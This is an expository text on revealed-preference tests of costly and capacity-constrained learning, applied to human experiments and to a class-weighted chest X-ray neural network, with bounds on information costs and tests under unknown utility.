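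Testers often pool subjects because each one provides too little data. In the shapes task, for example, each participant had only two rounds at the highest reward. If each subject makes up the same share of the data in every problem, and all have the same utility function, pooling can hide violations but cannot create them. The pooled payoff is then the average of the subjects' payoffs. The pooled payoff from borrowed information is at most the average of what each subject could have earned by borrowing, because the pooled table doesn't show who made which choice. So if every subject satisfies NIAS together with NIS or NIAC, the pooled probabilities do as well. Pooling therefore can't have caused the violation of NIS in the ball-guessing task, and at least some participants must have had a variable capacity. But pooled accuracy can still rise with the reward when one subject's accuracy falls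 by 10 points and another's rises by 20, which hides the first subject's decline.

Pooling can create violations if the mix of subjects differs between problems. Suppose skilled subjects are right 80% of the time at any reward and unskilled ones 60%. If three-quarters of the low-reward group but only a quarter of the high-reward group are skilled, pooled accuracy falls from 75% to 65% as the reward rises. The pooled data violate NIAC, although every subject satisfies it. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* therefore recommends giving each subject all the rewards in random order.

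Pooling can also make a pattern look more general than it is. In the pooled shapes data, accuracy rose from 63% at 1 point to 68% at 32 points (p < 0.01). The 2025 version of *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* separates the participants by difficulty. Accuracy rose from 72% to 80% for the easiest displays, but only from 58% to 59% for the hardest (p = 0.31). NIS is still rejected for the hardest displays, but the rejection comes from higher accuracy at intermediate rewards.

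With a neural network, the tester may have several training runs instead of several subjects. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs with the same loss function give two different networks. Pooling ten runs can hide one whose threshold is badly wrong. It can also create a violation of NIAC if one run under the high-stakes loss gets stuck at poor accuracy and lowers the average for that loss, even though the other runs would pass.

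Ten networks tested on the same 1,000 parts do not provide 10,000 independent cases. A bootstrap that resamples only the parts shows how the results for these ten networks might change with other parts, but not how another ten networks would perform. Resampling only the parts is enough for a factory deciding whether to install one particular network. An engineer who wants to know whether the training procedure satisfies NIAC has to resample the training runs as well, and needs enough runs under each loss function to see how much they vary.

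## Applying the tests to a neural network that reads chest X-rays

Caplin and colleagues tested CheXNeXt, a neural network that Pranav Rajpurkar and others built in 2018 to detect chest diseases in X-rays. They retrained it under three loss functions and found that its scores satisfied NIAS, violated NIS and satisfied NIAC. On their account, the network makes good use of what it has learned and learns as if learning were costly. The evidence for the NIAS and NIS results is fairly strong, but the scores satisfied NIAC by such a small margin that the data are barely enough to distinguish a pass from a failure.

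### The experiment

The images come from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays that software labelled for 14 diseases. Caplin and colleagues used only the pneumonia label, which about 1,400 of the images (1.27%) have. The network has 121 layers and almost seven million adjustable parameters, and it gives each image a score $a$ between 0 and 1.

The loss is cross-entropy with a weight $\beta$ on pneumonia:

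$$L_\beta(a,y)=\begin{cases}-\beta\log a & \text{if the image shows pneumonia } (y=1),\\ -(1-\beta)\log(1-a) & \text{if it does not } (y=0).\end{cases}$$

Engineers often weight classes this way when one class is rare or one kind of error is worse than the other. The experiment used weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.99, an image with pneumonia counts 99 times as much as one without. Rajpurkar's team had used roughly this weight, which gives the few pneumonia images about the same total influence as all the others.

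Because training is partly random, Caplin and colleagues trained many networks with each weight and averaged their scores. They scored each image only with networks that had not been trained on it. In their appendix, they report 480 networks per weight, 96 of which contribute to any one image's score, but in a footnote they report about 400 runs per weight. The experiment took about 1,800 hours of computing.

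### The score that minimises the loss

Suppose the network's information implies a probability $\gamma$ that an image shows pneumonia. The expected loss from a score $a$ is

$$-\beta\gamma\log a-(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)\log(1-a).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\beta\gamma}{a}=\frac{(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)}{1-a},$$

and solving for $a$ gives the best score:

$$a=\frac{\beta\gamma}{\beta\gamma+(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)}.$$

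This is a minimum because the expected loss is convex in $a$. The odds of the best score, $a/(1-a)$, equal the odds of pneumonia multiplied by $\beta/(1-\beta)$. That factor is 1 for equal weights and 99 for a weight of 0.99.

| Probability of pneumonia | Best score, β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27% | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
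| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

At the highest weight, a network with no information about an image except the overall rate of pneumonia should give it a score of 0.56. A doctor who read that score as a probability would overestimate the risk by a factor of 44.

The remedy is to run the formula backwards. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derive the corrected score

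$$\gamma=\frac{(1-\beta)\,a}{\beta+(1-2\beta)\,a},$$

which turns 0.56 back into 1.27%. They prove that the same correction works for any smooth, strictly proper loss with class weights, including squared error. They also prove that the corrected scores are calibrated exactly when the original scores satisfy NIAS. Unlike temperature scaling, the correction has no constant to estimate from data, because the engineer chose $\beta$.

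An equivalent formula was already in use for networks trained on resampled data. If an engineer raises the ratio of pneumonia images to healthy ones tenfold, by copying the former or discarding the latter, the best score has ten times the true odds, just as it does with a weight of 10/11. The correction then adjusts for a wrong prior, whereas with class weights the prior is right and the correction removes the effect of the incentives on the score.

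### The scores follow the curve

To test NIAS, Caplin and colleagues sorted the images into ten equal groups by score and plotted each group's pneumonia rate against its average score. With equal weights, the points lie close to the line where score and rate are equal. As the weight rises, they move away from that line but stay close to the curve the formula predicts. The network therefore passes NIAS, even though its raw scores are badly miscalibrated at a weight of 0.99, as they should be under that loss.

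The evidence comes from inspecting plots with ten points per weight on a logarithmic scale, without a formal test. It is still hard to dismiss, because the formula has no free parameter and the predicted distortion is very large. The plots can't rule out small errors within or between the groups, and such errors matter later.

Caplin and colleagues think that averaging probably explains why the scores fit so well, because single deep networks tend to be overconfident. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines other chest X-ray models and finds all of them miscalibrated to some degree. One of them, which detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in the same collection of images, is overconfident. The fact that the averaged CheXNeXt networks pass is therefore no reason to expect another X-ray classifier to pass.

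### The rejection of fixed capacity

The value matrix gives the lowest loss that each set of information allows under each loss function:

| | Information learned at β = 0.7 | At β = 0.9 | At β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with β = 0.7 | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
| Loss with β = 0.9 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| Loss with β = 0.99 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

The smallest number in each row is in the first column. If the network always used the best information it could get, the smallest number would be on the diagonal. An engineer who wants the lowest loss at a weight of 0.99 would do better to train at 0.7 and then convert the scores.

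Three of the six NIS inequalities fail in the sample. Caplin and colleagues estimated the sampling error from 10,000 bootstrap samples, tested each inequality separately and applied a Bonferroni correction. They rejected NIS with a p-value of 0.001. They therefore also rejected the idea that training picks the best option from a fixed feasible set, which they called the "folk theory of machine learning" in an earlier version of the article.

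The violations amount to 0.08% of the loss for a weight of 0.9 and about 0.4% for 0.99. These percentages understate their size, because most of the loss is unavoidable for a network that can't identify pneumonia reliably. A better comparison is with how much the network's learning reduced the loss. The article doesn't report this reduction, but it can be calculated from the score formula. A network that gave every image the best single score would have losses of about 0.0402, 0.0367 and 0.0154 under the three loss functions. What the networks learned reduced these losses by between 7% and 11%. At a weight of 0.99, the reduction was about 0.0017, and the better information would have increased it by another 0.00005, or 3%, which is a real but modest violation.

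Caplin and colleagues suggest that a higher weight on pneumonia leads to worse information because it lowers the weight on the far more numerous healthy images, which makes learning less worthwhile. They also mention practical ways the loss function can affect how much a network learns. For example, the training program makes smaller adjustments when progress stalls.

Noise is another possible explanation. The network learned from batches of 16 images, and if the batches were random, about four in five contained no pneumonia. At a weight of 0.99, a single pneumonia image in a batch would count more than six times as much as the other 15 combined, so the training updates would swing sharply whenever one appeared. This could leave the network with worse information and produce the same value matrix as weighing costs against benefits would, even though nothing in the program does that weighing.

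### How narrowly costly learning passes

For NIAC, Caplin and colleagues report the matrix of shortest paths that the Floyd–Warshall algorithm produces, here called $W$ as before, although the article calls it $D$. In units of $10^{-5}$, with rows and columns in the same order as in the value matrix, it is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&2.548&12.467\\-2.529&0&9.938\\-6.993&-4.463&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal contains only zeros, so no cycle lowers the total loss and the sample satisfies NIAC. Caplin and colleagues therefore cannot reject costly learning at any significance level.

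The reason is clearest for the information learned at a weight of 0.99. Replacing it with the information learned at 0.9 would reduce the loss by about 10 units at a weight of 0.7, but by only 4.463 at a weight of 0.99. If the cost of switching to the better information is between those two amounts, the switch is worthwhile at 0.7 but not at 0.99.

The comparison between 0.7 and 0.9 is much closer. Using the information from 0.9 would raise the loss at 0.7 by 2.548 units, and using the information from 0.7 would lower the loss at 0.9 by 2.529. The article doesn't add these two entries, but a reader can:

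$$2.548-2.529=0.019.$$

The network passes by 0.019 units, or 0.00000019, which is about three millionths of the combined loss in the two problems. Every other cycle raises the loss by at least 5.4 units, so whether the network passes depends on this one pair.

According to a footnote in the article, only 53% of the bootstrap samples satisfy NIAC. If nearly all the failures come from this pair and the estimates are roughly normal, the sum of 0.019 has a standard error of about 0.25, about 13 times its size. A true value slightly below zero would be almost as compatible with the data. The data therefore neither reject nor support costly learning.

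Caplin and colleagues nevertheless describe the test as powerful, pointing out that any reordering of the three information structures would have violated NIAC in the sample. In a 2022 presentation, they add that 83.3% of 100 million random data sets failed, the share expected if only one of the six possible orders passes.

Every reordering of the information would make the data fail the test, but by very different amounts. Swapping the information learned at 0.7 and 0.9 would make them fail by 0.019 units, exactly the margin by which they now pass. The other four reorderings would make them fail by at least 5.4 units. The sample therefore gives a reason to think that the information from 0.99 is in the right place, but almost no reason to prefer either order for the other two. A random assignment would have a one in three chance of putting the information from 0.99 in the right place.

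The margin is also sensitive to how the value matrix was calculated. Caplin and colleagues used the formula to convert scores into probabilities, rather than measuring the pneumonia rate at each score, because this avoids the problems of binning. They based this choice on the calibration plots. Suppose the conversion is slightly wrong for a tenth of the images, so that the networks trained at 0.7 imply a probability of 2.1% where the true rate is 2.0%. Correcting this would lower the first entry in the first column by about 0.17 units and the second by about 0.19. The sum would fall from 0.019 to slightly below zero, and the network would fail the test. An error of 0.1 percentage points could not be detected in the calibration plots, because a tenth of the images is about 11,200, and a rate of 2% in a group of that size has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points.

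### The scale of the loss

NIAC also depends on the scale of each loss function, a problem that more data would not remove. Multiplying a loss function by a constant does not change the best scores, but in the costly-learning model it changes what is worth learning, because the stakes change while the cost of information stays the same. The rule that the two weights add up to 1 sets this scale only by convention.

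The network may not respond to the scale of the loss at all. Caplin and colleagues trained it with Adam, a standard method that adjusts each parameter according to the slope of the loss relative to the typical size of recent slopes. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every slope by the same constant, so the adjustments hardly change. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) remark in *Misaligned by Design* that engineers would in practice offset such a change by adjusting the learning rate.

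Suppose, then, that a slightly larger loss would have produced the same networks. Making the loss with a weight of 0.9 just 1% larger would turn the sum into

$$2.548-1.01\times 2.529=-0.006,$$

and the network would fail NIAC. Other conventions move the result in either direction. Autor and colleagues scale their losses so that giving every image the overall disease rates as its scores always produces the same loss. Applied to the three weights here, that rule would raise the sum to about 0.44. A rule that equalised the loss from the *best* single score would lower it to about −0.22.

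More generally, if training ignores scale, any violation of NIS becomes a violation of NIAC once the engineer multiplies the relevant loss by a large enough number. The two tests are then equivalent, so this network, which failed NIS, would also fail NIAC. Training it with the same class weights at several scales would show whether scale matters, but the published experiment varied only the weights.

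The same issue arises in the theoretical model in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026). The model predicts that class weights reduce what a network learns if they lower the marginal value of information. With cross-entropy loss, they lower it when neither weight is greater than 1, the weight each class has in the ordinary loss. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 meet this condition. Doubling them to 1.98 and 0.02 leaves the best scores unchanged but violates the condition, and the network could then in principle learn more than it would without weights.

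### One network, three weights and many runs

The experiment covers one architecture, one disease, one way of training and a narrow range of losses, all of which weight pneumonia more heavily than its absence. Caplin and colleagues also trained networks with equal weights, but used them only in the calibration plot. Adding them to the value matrix would have made NIAC harder to pass by chance.

The results also describe averages of many networks. A hospital might install only one, which could fail NIAS even though the average passes. The bootstrap resampled only the images, so the p-value of 0.001 doesn't account for variation between training runs, which could matter when the differences are this small.

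Averaging may create some of the differences between results at different weights, because Caplin and colleagues averaged the scores before converting them. Suppose two networks estimate the probability of pneumonia in an image at 1% and 3%. The average of their scores converts back to 1.99% at a weight of 0.7, close to the midpoint of 2%, but to 1.67% at a weight of 0.99. Two sets of networks with different weights could therefore produce different averages even if they had identical information. The effect on the value matrix depends on how much the networks disagree about the same image.

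### Evidence from other networks

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy have tested other image classifiers, but they treat the utility function as unknown. The nearest thing to a replication is *Misaligned by Design*, whose authors include all three of the original ones. Autor and colleagues compare two ways of preparing a classifier for a loss that gives one class 99 times the weight of any other. One is to train with that loss. The other is to train with equal weights and convert the scores afterwards. They trained five networks each way for every task, and report the average weighted loss at the best point in training:

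| Class with the extra weight | Trained with weights | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

The first four rows use the same X-ray collection. The last two use CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs, and vision transformers, a different type of network. In every row, applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than training with them. In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five networks trained without weights also did better than the best of the five trained with them. The advantage of information learned at lower weights is therefore not limited to pneumonia or to one architecture,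 and it doesn't depend on averaging hundreds of networks.

The comparison is less clean than the value matrix because Autor and colleagues convert the scores of the networks trained without weights, but not those of the networks trained with weights. If training with weights makes a network overconfident, part of the difference comes from bad scoring of good information. The results can't be explained by a fixed feasible set together with optimal scoring, but they alone don't show which of the two assumptions is false.

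Autor and colleagues attribute the difference to learning. A network has to learn how likely each class is and then choose a score, and the loss function gives it an incentive to do both. Suppose a network learns enough to raise its probability for an image from 30% to 60%. With equal weights, its best score rises from 0.30 to 0.60. With a weight of 0.99, it rises only from 0.977 to 0.993, so the incentive to learn is much weaker. At very low probabilities the effect can reverse, and Autor and colleagues accept that weights might improve learning in some tasks.

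They also consider a statistical explanation, that weighted estimates are less precise. They reject it because training with weights still beats training without them when the scores aren't converted. But unconverted scores do badly under a weighted loss however good the information behind them is, so this comparison doesn't rule out noise as the reason the information gets worse.

Both explanations lead to much the same advice for an engineer, which is to train without weights and apply them afterwards. Gans adds that this works only if the people who use the scores also apply the right threshold. If they find that too difficult, building the weights into the training may be better, even if it produces poorer information.

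None of this tests costly learning. To test it, Autor and colleagues would also need to report how well the information learned with weights performs under the equal-weight loss. Without that figure, only one side of the cycle can be calculated, and the original experiment's result of 0.019 units remains the closest test of NIAC on a neural network with a known loss.

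## Recovering what the system knew and what learning cost it

When a system passes the tests, at least one combination of information and cost explains its choices, and usually many do. An observer who wants to know what the system knew, or what learning cost it, must find what all these explanations have in common.

### Different beliefs behind the same action

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Revealed Bayesian Learning*, work through an example that carries over to the factory. Suppose half of a batch of 1,000 parts are faulty. In problem A, the detector has to call each part faulty or sound, and earns 1 for a correct call and nothing for a wrong one. In problem B, it can also refer a part to an inspector, which earns 0.8 whether or not the part is faulty. It makes these choices:

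| Problem and action | Faulty parts | Sound parts | Revealed posterior of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: call faulty | 400 | 100 | 0.8 |
| A: call sound | 100 | 400 | 0.2 |
| B: call faulty | 250 | 0 | 1 |
| B: call sound | 50 | 200 | 0.2 |
| B: refer | 200 | 300 | 0.4 |

In problem A, the detector may have given each of the 500 parts it called faulty a 0.8 probability of being faulty. Or it may have been certain that 250 of them were faulty and given the other 250 a probability of 0.6. Calling a part faulty is the best choice at a probability of either 1 or 0.6, so the table combines the two groups and shows only their average, 0.8.

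The revealed posteriors therefore show the least that the detector could have known. To find the other possibilities, the observer splits each revealed posterior $\gamma_a$ into several beliefs $\gamma$ with weights $b(\gamma\mid a)$ that add up to 1, such that

$$\gamma_a=\sum_{\gamma}b(\gamma\mid a)\,\gamma \qquad\text{and}\qquad a \text{ is optimal at every } \gamma \text{ with } b(\gamma\mid a)>0 .$$

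The first requirement keeps the table the same, and the second keeps the choices optimal. The talk calls the result a *mean and optimality preserving spread*. Blackwell's notion of a spread has only the first requirement, and in *Rationalizable Learning*, Caplin and colleagues likewise refine it to take account of optimality. Under the second requirement, for example, the detector cannot have given any part it called faulty a 0.4 probability of being faulty, because calling that part sound would have been better.

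In problem A, the detector could still have assigned the parts it called faulty any probabilities of a fault between 0.5 and 1 that average 0.8. But in problem B, calling a part sound is optimal only if the probability of a fault is at most 0.2. The average for the parts called sound is exactly 0.2, so the detector must have assigned that probability to every one of them.

Choices generally reveal more when the available actions distinguish more finely between beliefs. The X-ray network is an extreme case, because under its loss function each score is optimal at only one probability of pneumonia. If the scores satisfy NIAS exactly, they therefore reveal the whole information structure. This is one reason Caplin and colleagues prefer scores to yes-or-no predictions. Sorting the scores into bins would again group different beliefs together.

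At the other extreme, the observer may know only how often the system took each action. Doval and colleagues characterise the distributions of beliefs that remain possible. If the factory knew only that half the parts were faulty and that the detector called half of all parts faulty in problem A, the detector could have had complete information about which parts were faulty or none at all.

### Narrowing the possibilities

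Caplin and colleagues show that assumptions about how the system learns can rule out more of these structures. One way to see how many more is to calculate how useful the information from problem A would have been in problem B. The revealed information would have yielded 0.80 per part there, the same as referring every part. If the detector's beliefs in problem A were instead as spread out as the table allows, it would have been certain about 600 parts and completely unsure about the other 400, and this information would have yielded 0.92 per part in problem B.

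Costly learning rules out the second possibility. The detector earned 0.80 per part in problem A and 0.85 in problem B, or 1.65 in total, and under costly learning, swapping the information between the two problems could not have raised that total. With the information from problem B, the detector would have earned at least 0.75 in problem A, so with the information from problem A it could have earned at most 0.90 in problem B. Under capacity-constrained learning, this limit falls to 0.85, because the information from problem A was also feasible in problem B and so could not have earned the detector more than it did there.

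| Assumption | Payoff in B from the information used in A |
|---|---|
| Acts optimally on some information | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| Costly learning | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Capacity-constrained learning | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Same information in both problems | 0.85 |

The last assumption nearly determines what the detector knew. In problem B, it would have called any part with a probability below 0.2 sound, which would have brought the average for the parts it called sound below 0.2. It cannot have held any such beliefs, so if it had the same information in problem A, it must have given all 500 parts it called sound there a probability of exactly 0.2. It was certain about the 250 parts it called faulty in problem B, and would have called them faulty in problem A too. The other 250 parts it called faulty in problem A must have probabilities that average 0.6 and lie between 0.5 and 0.8.

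The precision of these conclusions depends as much on the assumption as on the choices. If the detector looked for different things in the two problems, which would also fit the table, most of the conclusions no longer follow.

### Bounds on the cost of information

Costs are easier to compare than beliefs, because the observer doesn't need to know exactly what the system learned. NIAC came from the inequality $K(m)-K(n)\le D(m,n)$, where $K(m)$ is the cost of the information the system truly had under loss function $m$. Swapping $m$ and $n$ gives a lower bound as well:

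$$-D(n,m)\;\le\;K(m)-K(n)\;\le\;D(m,n).$$

The extra cost of the information used under $m$ is at most what that information saved under $m$, and at least what it would have saved under $n$, where the system did without it. If the system knew more than it revealed, the true bounds are tighter, but these still hold.

In the ball-guessing experiment that *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* re-analyses, participants' accuracy rose from 67% to 71% when the reward rose from 5 points to 40. The better information was worth an extra 0.2 points at the low reward and 1.6 points at the high one. If the group behaved like a single optimal learner, the extra cost of that information was between those amounts.

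Caplin and Dean point out that a rich enough data set can make the bounds on cost arbitrarily tight. Suppose the experiment had included a reward of 20 points and accuracy there had been 69%. The first two percentage points of improvement would then have cost between 0.1 and 0.4 points, and the next two between 0.4 and 0.8. The bounds on the total would have narrowed from 0.2 and 1.6 points to 0.5 and 1.2.

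A third decision problem can also help by linking two others. The shortest paths $W$ from the Floyd–Warshall algorithm take every such link into account:

$$-W(n,m)\;\le\;K(m)-K(n)\;\le\;W(m,n).$$

In the earlier example with three loss functions that passed NIAC, comparing problems 1 and 3 directly shows only that the third structure costs between 2 less and 5 more than the first. But the second costs at least 2 more than the first, and the third at least 2 more than the second, so the third must cost at least 4 and at most 5 more than the first.

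For the X-ray network, the matrix that Caplin and colleagues report gives these bounds:

| Information compared | Extra pseudo-cost, in units of $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|
| Weight 0.7 over 0.9 | 2.529 to 2.548 |
| Weight 0.9 over 0.99 | 4.463 to 9.938 |
| Weight 0.7 over 0.99 | 6.993 to 12.467 |

The network behaves as if the information it learns at lower pneumonia weights has a higher learning cost. The information it learned at a weight of 0.7 reduced its loss by about 270 of these units, and the extra cost compared with the information it learned at 0.9 is only about 1% of that reduction.

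The first interval is only 0.019 wide because the network almost failed the NIAC test, so its width does not show how accurately the experiment measured the cost. When two problems are compared directly, the gap between the bounds is $D(m,n)+D(n,m)$, which is exactly the margin by which the pair satisfies NIAC. Because this margin is so small, a small sampling error could make the two bounds cross and leave no cost that fits. Caplin and colleagues give no sampling error for the bounds. The other two intervals are wider, so a small error is much less likely to make their bounds cross.

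These bounds apply only to differences in cost, because adding the same amount to every cost would change no choice. To bound the level of costs, the observer has to assume a starting point, usually that learning nothing has zero cost. At a weight of 0.99, what the network learned reduced its loss by about 170 units, so it can't have cost more than that, or the network would have done better to learn nothing. The information from 0.7 costs at most 12.467 units more, which puts its total cost between 7 and about 180 units. The experiment therefore barely constrains the level of the pseudo-cost.

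### Which assumptions about costs are testable

Caplin and Dean proved that three assumptions about the cost of information are untestable: that learning nothing costs nothing, that more information never costs less, and that choosing at random between two information structures costs no more than the average of their costs.

These assumptions could still be false. Caplin and Dean mention that a decision maker might be limited to a fixed set of signals and be unable to discard part of what it learns. For example, a detector might have a low-cost detailed scan but no low-cost way to get a cruder one. An optimal detector would never use the cruder scan, because the detailed one is at least as useful and costs less, so the violation would not affect its choices.

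The same reasoning applies to mixtures. Suppose one structure gives posteriors of 0.3 and 0.7, another gives 0.1 and 0.9, and a third gives all four with equal probability. In every decision problem, the third is worth the average of the other two. If it cost more than their average cost, at least one of them would always be a better choice, so an optimal system would never use it.

Caplin and Dean compare their result with Afriat's theorem about shoppers. Suppose a finite list of purchases can be explained by a utility function for which some slightly different basket is always better. Then it can also be explained by one that is continuous, increasing and *concave*, which roughly means that the shopper likes variety. A concave function can explain even the purchases of a shopper who dislikes mixing two goods, because at ordinary prices that shopper buys only one or the other. In both theories,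 the observer sees only the options that were worth choosing, and can fill in the rest with a well-behaved function.

More specific theories are more restrictive because they also assign costs to information structures the system never used. If the cost is proportional to the expected fall in entropy, a single constant determines the cost of every information structure. In the ball-guessing experiment, accuracy of 67% at 5 points implies a constant of about 7.1 points per unit of entropy (using natural logarithms). Going from 67% to 71% then costs about 0.23 points, which is within the bounds of 0.2 and 1.6. But with the same constant, going from 71% to 99.7% at the higher reward would cost about 4 points and earn more than 11. The entropy theory therefore predicts much higher accuracy than participants achieved, whereas a general cost function can make the cost of such accuracy exceed its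 benefit.

Entropy also depends only on the probabilities of the states, not on what the states are. A cost based on entropy alone should therefore be the same for telling 49 red balls from 51 as for telling 1 from 99, if the prior probabilities and the accuracy are the same. Anyone who looks at the screen will find the second task easier, and NIAC allows its cost to be lower.

Even a fully specified information cost can be tested only with some knowledge of the utility function. Lipnowski and Ravid (2022), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, consider an analyst who knows the cost of every information structure but not the payoffs. Finite data cannot refute any prediction based on the costs alone, except that technologically infeasible choices will not occur. The experiments described above could reject the entropy theory because the experimenters had set the rewards.

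### Pseudo-costs and real resources

A pseudo-cost is measured in units of loss, and nothing in its derivation connects it to time, electricity or money. It may still reflect a real feature of training, and Caplin and colleagues suggest a link with *implicit regularisation*. This idea comes from research on why large neural networks work well on new data even when nothing in the loss function discourages them from memorising their training data. On this account, the training procedure favours simpler models, as though the loss function had an extra term that penalised complexity. That term would play the same role as a pseudo-cost.

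The analogy between a complexity penalty and a pseudo-cost is attractive but untested. A complexity penalty applies to the trained model, while a pseudo-cost applies to the information that the model's predictions reveal, and two very different models can reveal the same information. If the two penalties coincided, the networks trained at a weight of 0.7 should be more complex than those trained at 0.99. The experiment didn't measure complexity, so we don't know whether they are.

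Training time is easier to measure. Caplin and colleagues propose future work on whether the learning costs reflect the computing resources a network uses. They note that the number of training passes through the data might depend on how quickly the loss settles. Their article gives only one rough figure, 90 minutes per run, for all three weights.

If training time were proportional to pseudo-cost, the bounds would limit the relative sizes of the gaps between the three training times, as well as their order. Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.7 should add about 25% to 57% as much time as lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9. Sampling error aside, a ratio outside this range would rule out proportionality. The pseudo-cost would then need another explanation, such as the noisier training updates at high weights, which could make the information worse without saving any resources.

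Language models that reason in text before answering offer a more direct comparison, because the observer can count the *tokens*, or pieces of text, that a model generates for each question. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions for a reward of 1, 10 or 100 per correct answer, and produces these results:

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 500 |
| 10 | 85% | 3,000 |
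| 100 | 86% | 4,000 |

The first increase in accuracy must have cost between 0.05 and 0.5, and it took 2,500 extra tokens. If the only cost is a fixed price per token, that price is between 0.00002 and 0.0002. The second increase must have cost between 0.1 and 1 and took 1,000 tokens, which implies a price between 0.0001 and 0.001. Any price between 0.0001 and 0.0002 fits both increases, so this model's pseudo-cost could be the cost of its tokens.

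Now suppose the last increase had taken only 100 more tokens. At a reward of 10, the model did not use those tokens, though they would have earned it an extra 0.1, so the price per token would have to be at least 0.001. But at the same reward it used 2,500 tokens to earn an extra 0.5, so the price could be at most 0.0002. The choices would still satisfy NIAC, because accuracy rises with the reward, but no fixed price per token could explain them.

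These figures are invented, and the experiments on X-rays and ball-guessing provide no evidence about tokens. A real test would also have to check that the extra tokens cause the extra accuracy. A model might write more when the stakes are high without learning anything from the extra text, or improve for some reason unrelated to length. An experimenter could test this by cutting the reasoning short at different points and measuring how accuracy changes.

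## Testing when the utility function is unknown

A factory that buys a detector may not know what losses the maker used to train it. The factory can still test whether *any* utility function, together with some information and some cost of acquiring that information, would explain the detector's choices.

If every outcome has the same utility, no change of action or information affects utility, so NIAS, NIS and NIAC all hold with equality. Any data would therefore pass the test unless the observer adds a restriction. To rule this out, Caplin and Martin require that, after at least one signal, the action taken is strictly better than some alternative. Caplin and Dean adopt the same rule for costly learning.

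The rule has to concern actions because ruling out constant utilities isn't enough. Suppose utility is 1 whenever a part is sound and 0 whenever it is faulty, whatever the detector does. This utility varies, but no action affects it, so it would fit any data, just as a constant utility would.

### The range of utilities that fit

The factory's original detector flagged 150 parts, 60 of them faulty, and passed 850, 40 of them faulty. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a missed fault costs an unknown amount $r$. NIAS then requires

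$$90\le 60r \quad\text{and}\quad 40r\le 810,$$

so $r$ can be anything from 1.5 to 20.25. Flagging is right when the probability of a fault is at least $1/(1+r)$, and this range puts that threshold anywhere between the two revealed posteriors, 0.047 and 0.4.

The data show the direction of the detector's preferences more clearly than their strength. If it preferred errors to correct decisions, both inequalities would reverse, and $r$ would have to be both below 1.5 and above 20.25, which is impossible. The data also rule out a preference for flagging every part or for passing every part.

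A better-informed detector's choices reveal less about its utility, because its revealed posteriors are further apart. A perfect detector fits every positive $r$. A detector that flags parts at random has a revealed posterior of 0.1 for both actions, which fits only $r=9$. At that value, the detector is indifferent between flagging and passing, so the strictness rule excludes it.

A second decision problem can narrow the range if the observer knows how the payoffs changed. In the detector example from the discussion of NIAC, if the factory knows only that the maker cut the missed-fault penalty to a fifth for version 2 and left the false-alarm penalty unchanged, NIAS for both versions requires the original missed-fault penalty to be between 1.67 and 20.25. Adding NIAC narrows this to between 2.5 and about 19.3, because outside that range the two versions would have done better with each other's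 information.

### Choices that no utility explains

Some choices fit no utility function except indifference. Suppose a decision maker has to open one of two boxes, and one box contains prize $x$ and the other prize $y$. Prize $x$ is in the left box 80% of the time. The decision maker opens the left box in 90% of the rounds where it contains $x$, and in 70% of the rounds where it contains $y$. In 1,000 rounds, this gives:

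| | Received $x$ | Received $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the left box | 720 | 140 |
| Opened the right box | 60 | 80 |

If the decision maker prefers $x$, it should have opened the left box in the 140 rounds where it opened the right one, because it would have received $x$ 80 times instead of 60. If it prefers $y$, it should have opened the right box in the 860 rounds where it opened the left one. The choices therefore violate NIAS under either preference. Under the bounds that Caplin and Martin derive for this case, a decision maker with a rate of 70% in the less likely state would pass only if its rate in the likely state were at least 92.5% or at most 17.5%.

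This conclusion depends on the prior. If $x$ were in the left box between about 44% and 75% of the time, the same rates of choice would fit a preference for $x$, so an observer who didn't know the prior couldn't rule out that preference. But some behaviour fails the test under every prior, such as opening the left box in 60% of rounds wherever $x$ is. If one box is more likely to contain the preferred prize, the decision maker should always open that box. If neither is, only indifference fits.

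The conclusion also depends on each prize being worth the same in both boxes. Suppose instead that missing $x$ is twice as bad when $x$ is in the right box. Opening the left box is then optimal if the chance that it contains $x$ is at least two-thirds. The revealed posterior that $x$ is in the left box is 84% when the decision maker opens the left box and 57% when it opens the right one, so the choices now satisfy NIAS.

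Other choices satisfy NIAS but still fit no utility, because they fail NIAC. Caplin and Dean give an example with two prizes and three actions:

| Action | Prize in state 1 | Prize in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $x$ | $y$ |
| $b$ | $y$ | $x$ |
| $c$ | $x$ | $x$ |

When all three actions are available, the decision maker always takes $a$ in state 1 and $b$ in state 2. When only $a$ and $b$ are available, it takes $a$ every time. The first set of choices shows that it prefers $x$ to $y$. The second set is then consistent with the decision maker having no information, as long as state 1 is at least as likely as state 2.

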